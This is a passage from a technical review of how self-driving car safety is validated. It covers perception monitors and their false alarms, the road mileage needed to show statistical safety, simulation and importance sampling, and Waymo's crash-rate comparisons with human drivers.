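The team tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the detector's output. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. They blamed inaccurate labels for 153 of the mismatches, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into several pieces.

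No misses in 7,565 cases is a good result, but it would be compatible with a true rate of one miss in about 2,500 even if the cases were independent, and frames from 16 scenes are far from independent. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Most importantly, the analysis doesn't cover false alarms. Bansal and colleagues' monitor is therefore verifiable and, within limits, sensitive, but its tolerance is unknown, roughly as Jackson and colleagues would have predicted.

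### Kinds of perception monitor

Most research on perception monitors gives up on proof and measures how many errors a monitor catches. The methods differ in what they compare.

A consistency check compares outputs that should agree, such as the obstacles detected by the camera and the radar, or by the same camera a moment apart. It misses errors when both outputs are wrong in the same way.

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the current input is unlike the data on which a learned component was trained. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) sort such inputs into four types. The object may belong to a category, such as dogs, that was missing from the network's training labels. The conditions may have changed, because of fog or a faulty sensor. A familiar object may be in an unfamiliar state, like an overturned truck.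 Or somebody may have tried to deceive the network, for example by painting false lane lines on the road.

One such detector, in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* by Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), records the numbers that each training image produces in an inner layer of the network and learns where they usually fall. It rejects a new image if its numbers fall elsewhere. The researchers chose a limit strict enough that the detector would reject 30% of the training images.

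The remaining method estimates uncertainty from the network's own output. A common measure is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the i-th possible answer. A network that gives "pedestrian" and "post" 50% each has an entropy of 1, and one that gives them 98% and 2% has an entropy of 0.14. But an over-confident network, like the one on Koopman's damp road, has low entropy even when an alarm is needed.

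Engineers can combine these methods. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs a consistency check with a detector for unfamiliar scenes, but its evaluation is only qualitative and doesn't test the switch to a fallback.

### When sensors disagree

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, tested consistency checks on version 7 of Apollo in a simulator. Apollo produces four lists of obstacles, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and a program that fuses all three. For each of the six pairs of lists, the monitor checked whether both had the same number of obstacles, whether matching obstacles were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether matching obstacles had the same label. It repeated these 18 tests every 0.3 seconds.

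A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which list is at fault, so the researchers also trained a probabilistic model to identify the faulty list from the pattern of failures. They used ten scenarios, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, and two turkeys. The model found only about 67% of the faults, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. Its overall accuracy was higher, at 93%, because most parts of the system are working at any given moment.

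A crude rule was better than the probabilistic model at detecting whether anything was wrong at all. The rule raised the alarm whenever any test failed and was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the model, which sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm.

In another scenario, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected the deer, and the disagreement set off an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and the lidar also missed it, so the sensors no longer disagreed. A car that brakes at the first alarm would stop in time, but one that waits for the alarm to persist might not. The team repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather, with similar warning times and no false alarms.

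### Unusual inputs and dangerous errors

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that are unlike the training data, but the car needs a warning when it is about to do something dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. For example, a network may handle a purple van well but miss a grey one in ordinary conditions.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* by Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describes a monitor that learned ten fuzzy rules from photographs taken by cars and from the mistakes an object detector made on them. Fuzzy rules describe conditions by degree instead of with sharp limits. These rules use the weather, road type, time of day and image quality. One marks a group of snowy city streets as conditions where the detector is reliable, and another marks a group of overcast city streets in the daytime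 as unreliable.

Engineers can read rules like these and use them to write an ODD, which is a real advantage over a neural network. As a monitor, though, the fuzzy rules did badly. Salvi and colleagues tested several methods on misses they classed as hazardous, where the detector had overlooked a car in the region ahead:

| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
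| Random guessing | 40% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 3% |

The researchers conclude that their monitor can improve safety without making the system less available, but their figures support only the claim about availability. The test images contained roughly a dozen hazardous misses, too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the monitor caught none of them and so showed no safety benefit.

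Even a real error may be harmless, such as failing to detect a pedestrian who is walking away on the far pavement. Guerin and colleagues measured how much this matters in a simulator where a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. They corrupted the camera image with smoke, glare, missing pixels and other faults, and a monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or an object appeared too suddenly. Across 53 runs, the monitor seemed to work well when they scored it image by image. It caught about three-quarters of the errors and rarely raised a false alarm.

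They then scored the same monitor by what happened to the car. About 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented half of those. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. That figure probably overstates the loss, because each run ended at the first emergency stop, so an early false alarm ruled out any further driving. But a real passenger would also notice one early false alarm more than the many times the monitor was right not to stop the car.

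### Monitors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. Their training data covers far more of the world than any driving dataset, so they might recognise dangers that nobody wrote a test for. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew a car's planned path on the view from its front camera and asked two small open models, Qwen and Cosmos, whether the path was safe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision in the simulator.

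| Monitor | Unsafe frames flagged | Safe frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The calibration uses conformal prediction, which chooses an alarm threshold from examples with known answers. In the basic method, engineers score n unsafe examples by how far the model was from calling each one unsafe. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of dangers they are willing to miss. With 856 examples and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 772nd score. If new unsafe frames come from the same source as the examples, the monitor will flag at least 90% of them on average. Marques and colleagues refined this method by giving more weight to examples that resemble the current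 scene.

The method limits missed dangers but not false alarms. The calibrated Qwen monitor flagged about 2,200 unsafe frames and 6,600 safe ones, so three-quarters of its alarms were false, even though an unusually high share of the test frames, about one in six, were unsafe.

Some driving models also produce written explanations, which give a monitor something else to compare. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 cases in which NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 produced both a written reason and a path. In 50 of them the reasoning was faulty, usually because it described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane.

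Among the other 100, the path didn't match the stated plan in 26. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, but even a perfect mismatch detector would flag 19 safe paths along with seven unsafe ones. The automatic detectors that Yu and colleagues built were imperfect and needed map data to distinguish a lane change from a bend in the road.

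### Twelve false alarms for each real danger

Danger is much rarer on the road than in any of these tests, so a larger share of alarms can be expected to be false. In an illustrative case, a car makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles. Its monitor runs 120 checks per mile, or one a second at 30 mph, and raises one false alarm per 100,000 checks.

- Checks per dangerous error: 10,000 × 120 = 1,200,000
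- False alarms per dangerous error: 1,200,000 ÷ 100,000 = 12

This monitor is right about safe moments 99.999% of the time, yet at least 12 of every 13 alarms are false. The share of false alarms rises as the car gets safer. If dangerous errors fall to one per million miles and the monitor stays the same, there are 1,200 false alarms for each real danger. The share also rises if the monitor checks more often. At the original rate of dangerous errors, checking every 0.3 seconds, as in the Apollo experiment, raises the number of false alarms for each real danger from 12 to 40.

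No experiment described here has shown a monitor with a false alarm rate near one per 100,000 checks. The calibrated vision-language models flagged about half of all safe frames, and ten simulated encounters with a deer are far too few to measure such a low rate.

The calculation treats every check as separate, which is pessimistic. A shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next few as well, so the 12 false alarms may come in two or three bursts. Engineers can program the car to brake only if an alarm lasts for three checks in a row, which removes brief glitches. But at one check a second and 50 km/h, the car travels 28 metres while waiting for the two extra checks.

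### What an unnecessary stop costs

With the same illustrative figures, a robotaxi that drives 200 miles a day would have a false alarm about every four days. How much that matters depends on how the car responds to the alarm.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h and brakes at 8 m/s² for something that isn't there. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, that driver needs a gap of about 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, and many drivers follow more closely. If the car slows at only 3 m/s², a gap of about 7 metres is enough. But the car then takes 32 metres to stop instead of 12, so the monitor has to raise the alarm sooner, when it has less evidence.

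Asking a person on board to take over is not an easy solution, because people who supervise a machine for long periods stop paying close attention. A driverless car that stops in its lane makes everyone behind it wait or pull out into other traffic. In some systems, a false alarm is itself dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that needs to make an emergency landing. If its monitor wrongly rejects every safe site, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it happens to be.

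*AutoAgent0* (2026) measured the cost of caution in a driving simulator with difficult, unfamiliar scenes. The researchers put several monitors around the same learned planner and counted how many of 160 routes it completed successfully:

| Monitor | Successful routes |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Braking when RSS distances are too short | 55.6% |
| Slowing when the planner is uncertain | 46.3% |
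| A language model that can choose to stop | 48.8% |
| AutoAgent0 | 83.8% |

All three of the simpler monitors made the car less likely to finish. A car that brakes for an obstacle with no plan for getting around it stays stopped until time runs out.

AutoAgent0 adds a way to get a stopped car moving again. Fixed rules check each proposed path against obstacles from a separate detector. If every path fails, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing on the left. The rules check that manoeuvre too, and if they reject it, the model uses the reasons to try again. In a related test, the rule check alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route but slightly lowered the success rate. With the full system, success rose to 83%, but collisions rose slightly to 0.145 per route because the car sometimes hit obstacles while trying to drive round them.

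Part of that improvement probably comes from better sensing. The planner used only cameras, while AutoAgent0's detector also used lidar. With a planner that already used lidar, AutoAgent0 raised the success rate only from 85% to 90%. The lidar planner alone did slightly better than the camera planner with AutoAgent0.

The vision-language model also takes seconds to answer. That is fast enough when the car has already stopped behind a wreck, but not when a child runs out in front of it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that a correct decision may still be unsafe if it comes too late. Emergency braking therefore depends on the fast rule check and the detector that supplies its data. When the researchers replaced the detector's output with the true positions of everything in the scene, the camera planner's success rate with AutoAgent0 rose from 83% to 90%.

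## How much testing would be enough

A road test covers the whole car at once. If the perception system misses a lorry or a monitor triggers the brakes for a shadow, the mistake will eventually cause a crash, whether or not anybody foresaw it. Engineers can estimate how many miles of driving they need before a lack of crashes is meaningful evidence of safety.

### The mileage calculation

Suppose that a self-driving car has fatal crashes at random, at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is

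(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So a developer whose cars drive

n ≈ 3 ÷ r

miles without a fatal crash can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. The claim means that a car with a rate of r or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the car is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

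The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, and used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that they match this rate, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

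The newest full-year rate, in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, is nearly the same. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) and the non-profit National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* each give a figure for 2026.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
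|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, January–March 2026 | 0.99 | 303 million |
| US, first half of 2026 (NSC) | 1.12 | 267 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |
| Mississippi, 2025 | 1.52 | 197 million |

The first quarter of a year usually has a low rate, so the third row probably overstates the change. The last two rows matter more. The safer the local drivers are, the longer a car has to drive to show that it matches them, and a national average would be too low a standard for a robotaxi in Boston.

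Testing for less serious events takes far fewer miles. Using rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million miles are needed for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. But a good record on minor crashes is weaker evidence about deaths, because a car could reliably avoid minor collisions in slow traffic and still fail to detect pedestrians at night.

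Carmakers already use this kind of calculation for simpler functions. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example for automatic emergency braking from ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise without any part breaking. The system may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers had one such collision every 500,000 miles, a test would need to cover about 1.5 million miles without needless braking, which is affordable.

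For a car that drives itself, the same derivation requires more test driving than is feasible. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that a Level 3 car, which drives itself but may ask a person to take over, needs about as much road testing as a Level 2 car. The statistics don't support this, so the suggestion seems to be based on what companies can manage.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

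The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. Even a good car will often fail that test:

| True death rate of the car | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| 20% lower | 2.4 | 9% |
| 80% lower | 0.6 | 55% |
| 90% lower | 0.3 | 74% |

After a death, the developer has to drive further and compare the number of deaths with the number that human drivers would have caused. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a car that is 20% safer would cause about 43. But chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about 6.6, its square root. A gap of 11 is barely large enough for 95% confidence that the car is safer, and a developer whose car is 20% safer has only an even chance of seeing a gap that large.

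For an 80% chance of success, Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − λ))²

where h is the human death rate and λ is the car's. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of success. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers then needs 11 billion miles. If it is only 5% safer, the gap h − λ is a quarter as large, and because the formula squares it, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock call that number "almost ludicrous".

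The fatality rate for human drivers also changes during the test. According to NHTSA, it fell from 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. This 20% drop is as large as the improvement that the 11-billion-mile test is meant to detect.

The assumption of a hundred cars is out of date. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each drive 200 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in four and a half months and 11 billion in about 15 years. Waymo's fleet has already driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. Large fleets make the calculation useful for checking cars already in service. But Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could show that cars are safe before the public uses them, and it still can't show this for deaths.

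### Earlier results on aircraft software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem more than twenty years before the RAND report. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years.

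Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

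The reliability target for cars is much lower. At an average of 30 mph, US drivers are involved in one death per 3 million hours, so the flight system has to be about 3,000 times as reliable per hour. Butler and Finelli's result therefore means that testing can't prove aircraft software is reliable enough, while for cars such testing is possible but slow and expensive.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what somebody with no prior opinion should expect of a program that has run for t hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

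t ÷ (t + s)

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so for such an observer, a car that has driven 100 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving another 100 million without one.

Debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In one command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

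### Giving credit for evidence from before the test

Developers already know something about a car before they road-test it, from simulator results, code reviews and perhaps a proof about a simple checker. Bayesian inference turns this knowledge into a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody knows enough to do that without adding assumptions. When there are few or no deaths to outweigh these assumptions, they can determine the result.

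Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a confidence θ that the car's death rate is at or below a target ε. The paper also sets a floor below which no car's rate can fall. Of all the priors that fit these two constraints, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

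When nobody has died, the most pessimistic prior has only two possibilities. Either the rate is exactly ε, with probability θ, or it is just above p, the rate that the developer wants to rule out. Each mile without a death makes the second possibility a little less likely. Rearranging the result for 95% confidence gives

n = ln(19 · (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The 19 is there because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. With p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a hundred times lower, the distances are:

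| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The second row nearly matches Kalra and Paddock's answer, so their test is about right for somebody who gives the car an even chance of being extremely safe, which is already a generous assumption.

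The reduction in testing in the third row depends on the grounds for 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer could support this confidence with a safety system simple enough to verify by conventional methods. But such a simple system usually has to rely on the car's perception, so that much confidence is hard to justify this way.

A death also greatly increases the miles required under this method. One death raises the ordinary test's requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. For the assessor who was 90% confident, it raises the conservative requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the most pessimistic prior assigns the 90% to the car being so close to perfect that a death would be almost impossible. The death is therefore strong evidence against that possibility.

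### What a new software release does to the count

All these calculations assume that the car does not change during the test. But developers change their software constantly, often because the test has revealed a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. In their view, the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be running the new version for a long time without a failure.

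Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most of the code and training data usually stay the same. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much those miles are worth. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident in the old version, which then drove 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of that, it needs about 19 million. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the old version's total.

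The last figure looks absurd, since the developer now has more evidence than before, but the strong belief about safety applied only to the old version. The assessor believes only that the new version is probably no worse, and a one-in-five doubt about that is large compared with the 5% that the test allows.

A fleet of 2,000 robotaxis, each driving 200 miles a day, would take about seven weeks to cover 19 million miles and about fourteen months to cover 170 million. A company that releases software every month would finish neither test before the next release. A company would also need the same number of miles to test unchanged software in a new city, because the roads and the weather differ. For an end-to-end network, 99% confidence is probably too high a standard, since retraining to fix a fault can change the network's behaviour in unrelated situations.

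### Choosing the scenarios

Nearly all the miles in a road test are uneventful. Scenario-based testing skips them and puts the car straight into situations that might be difficult, in a simulator, on a test track or on a public road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes how testers write these tests. They first describe a situation in words, such as "the car meets a stopped lorry while a van approaches", and put the description into a form that a computer can read. They then set a range for each quantity, perhaps 30–60 km/h for the car's speed and 20–200 metres for the distance to the van. Each test uses one value from each range.

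The number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of quantities that vary in a scenario. Ten quantities with ten values each already give 10 billion combinations. Testers often stop when they have covered a chosen share of the combinations, but that share depends on how finely they divided the ranges. It also doesn't measure the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after they have dealt with every hazard they know about, because a car might pass 99% of its scenarios and fail in one that occurs every day.

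Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the car much safer. A thousand faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years add up to one failure every five years. A single fault that causes a failure every five years is just as dangerous, and ordinary driving would reveal it much sooner than any given one of the thousand. Zhao and colleagues used simple models to compare scenario testing with testing by miles driven and found that neither is always better. To estimate risk from scenario tests, testers also need road data on how often each kind of scenario occurs.

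### Making rare events common

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for failures. A learning program controls the simulated surroundings, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the sensor readings. It earns a reward when the car crashes and loses points for doing anything improbable. Over many runs, it converges on the most likely way for the car to crash. Engineers used an early version to look for failures in ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The method finds failures to fix but doesn't estimate a crash rate, so no one can say how many miles of driving it replaces.

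Importance sampling does estimate a rate. Testers make dangerous events much more common in the simulator than on the road, then reduce the weight of each result to compensate. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* uses the example of one car following another. To put invented numbers on that example, suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car under test hits it in 1% of those cases. The true chance of a crash is then one in a million per encounter. Ten thousand ordinary runs would include about one case of hard braking and almost certainly no crash.

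Now the testers make the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs:

1. Of 10,000 runs, 5,000 include hard braking, and about 50 of those end in a crash.
2. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common as on the road (0.5 ÷ 0.0001), so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
3. The estimate is 50 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 10,000, which is one in a million.

Ordinary simulation would need 50 million runs to produce 50 crashes, so the test is 5,000 times as fast.

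The speed-up depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one gentle encounter out of 100,000 because of an unsuspected fault. The true risk is then 11 in a million. But the 5,000 gentle runs have only a 5% chance of including such a crash, so 19 times out of 20 the testers will still report a risk of about one in a million.

Careful testers would notice the problem if they also calculated an upper limit on the crash rate. By the rule from the start of this section, 5,000 gentle runs without a crash show only that the crash rate in gentle encounters is below 3 in 5,000. To claim a rate close to one in a million, the testers have to assume that gentle encounters are safe or run millions of them.

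Some methods find the dangerous region step by step. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, testers can define six stages of increasing danger so that one run in ten gets from each stage to the next. They then multiply six chances of about 10%, each of which takes only a few hundred runs to estimate. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, refines this approach with a program that replaces the sharp boundaries between stages with gradual ones and calculates which small changes to a scenario would bring the car closer to a crash. An earlier paper by members of the same team, the one about the car that runs a red light to escape a truck, reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over ordinary random simulation.

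Feng and colleagues reported a far larger one in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Reinforcement learning normally struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is harmless and provides no information about crashes. They removed the harmless moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. They then weighted the results, as in importance sampling, so that the final crash rate was still an estimate for normal traffic.

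Researchers drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing. At those rates, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. But these figures apply only to crashes that the simulated drivers can cause with the manoeuvres available to them. A car that fails to notice a photograph on the back of a lorry would pass unless the simulation included the photograph.

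### Situations missing from the simulator

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method starts from a given description of the driving environment, so "all failures are in the modeled domain by definition." A situation missing from the rules can therefore be missing from the simulator too. If the simulator has no live eels, for example, no sampling method will produce them.

Suppose simulation proves that the situations it includes cause only a tenth as many deaths as human drivers do. To match human drivers overall, the developer still has to show that everything else causes fewer than 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles. If the only evidence is driving on the road without a death, that takes about 300 million miles under the mileage formula. This is slightly more than the original test, so the simulation has not reduced the road testing needed.

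Developers can put an upper limit on the risk from missing scenarios with less driving if they count every situation that their simulator could not have produced, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If test cars drive 30 million miles without meeting one, such situations probably occur less than once in 10 million miles. If at most one in a hundred of them would kill somebody, they cause less than one death per billion miles. However, the one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, and developers may miss a new situation if the car's software does not flag it. If there is a heavy tail, the cars will also keep meeting new situations, and the count will never reach zero.

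Developers are also trying to make simulators less dependent on the scenarios engineers think of by using world models, which are networks that have learned from recordings to generate what the sensors would show next. GAIA-2, which the British developer Wayve published in 2025, generates video from several cameras at once and lets engineers set the weather, the road layout and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo's world model, announced in 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and also produces lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of videos, Waymo could generate scenes that its cars had never recorded, including a tornado and an elephant in the road.

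This is an advance on a simulator in which an artist has to build every object. A strange scene is easy to test once somebody has thought of it, and random variation may produce some that nobody has thought of. The model can draw an elephant, but that doesn't show that the elephant's movements or lidar reflections are right. Testers can use a generated scene to find a fault, but they can't include it in an estimate of the crash rate until they know how often the scene occurs on real roads.

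### Checking a simulator against the road

A simulator's predictions may be wrong even for situations it includes. More human-like traffic changed the ranking of planners in Peng and colleagues' tests, and Ghalan and colleagues' steering network reacted differently to two kinds of artificial fog that looked similar.

The direct check would be to compare the death rate that the simulator predicts with the rate on the road. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many deaths anyone would need to measure a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence:

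(1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96

At the human death rate, cars would drive about 8.8 billion miles before 96 deaths occurred, and safer cars would have to drive even farther. Checking a simulator's prediction about deaths this way would require driving the distance that the simulator was supposed to save.

Developers can check a simulator's predictions about common events, such as hard braking or minor collisions, with a few million miles of real driving. A simulator that gets these wrong is no good for predicting deaths, and even an accurate one may still be wrong about deaths, because fatal crashes tend to involve higher speeds and stranger behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous way to measure how realistic a simulator is or to convert a lack of realism into an amount of risk. They propose a measure that compares the risk estimated from simulated tests with that from real ones, but present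 it as a first step.

Betschinske and colleagues, with funding from the car-parts maker Continental, reviewed the known ways of shortening road tests. Several looked promising, but all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

Engineers sometimes need simulation even when they have road data. If a monitor brakes and nothing happens, the recording doesn't show whether there would have been a crash otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car and everyone around it would have done, and the result depends on how they model other drivers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) illustrates this with an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a monitor, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers.

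A less detailed log would record only four failures. Salako and Muhammad prove that attempts to assume the worst about the missing details can still make the software look safer than the evidence justifies. Engineers need to know what kind of mistake the car made in a mile of driving before they can use that mile as evidence, and sometimes they can find out only by using a simulator.

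## Crash records of deployed fleets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. The cars operated in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. People drive in the same cities, so researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers without a simulator.

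### Waymo's figures

The percentages below come from the September 2026 release of the comparison that Waymo publishes on its safety hub. The crash counts follow from those percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
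| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human figure. With this many miles, those errors are the bigger concern.

The first row, which made headlines such as Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), is based on three crashes. Waymo includes a crash in that row only when a police report confirms its severity, and marks it "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. The previous release covered the 220 million miles to March. Waymo's figure of 47 crashes avoided and the 94% reduction reported by Quartz (2026) imply that it also included three serious crashes. Either the cars drove another 51 million miles without a serious crash, or some police reports were late. Late reports would make little difference, because even five more serious crashes would leave the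 reduction at 86%.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

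### Building the human benchmark

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo developed the method in two peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2024) found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second paper (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. According to Waymo's summary, it found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

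The human benchmark for injuries takes four steps:

1. Collect police crash records and estimates of miles driven for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles that crashed instead of the crashes.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most.
4. Add the injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total.

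The second step matters a lot. Waymo's count includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so the benchmark has to count every crashed vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first number makes Waymo look about 1.7 times as bad as it should.

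The fourth step favours Waymo but is reasonable, because companies must report every injury that anyone alleges, while many drivers settle crashes at the roadside without reporting them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks, which probably biases those two comparisons slightly against its cars.

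### A check by the insurers' institute

The best outside study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It starts with the crash reports that companies have had to file with NHTSA since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

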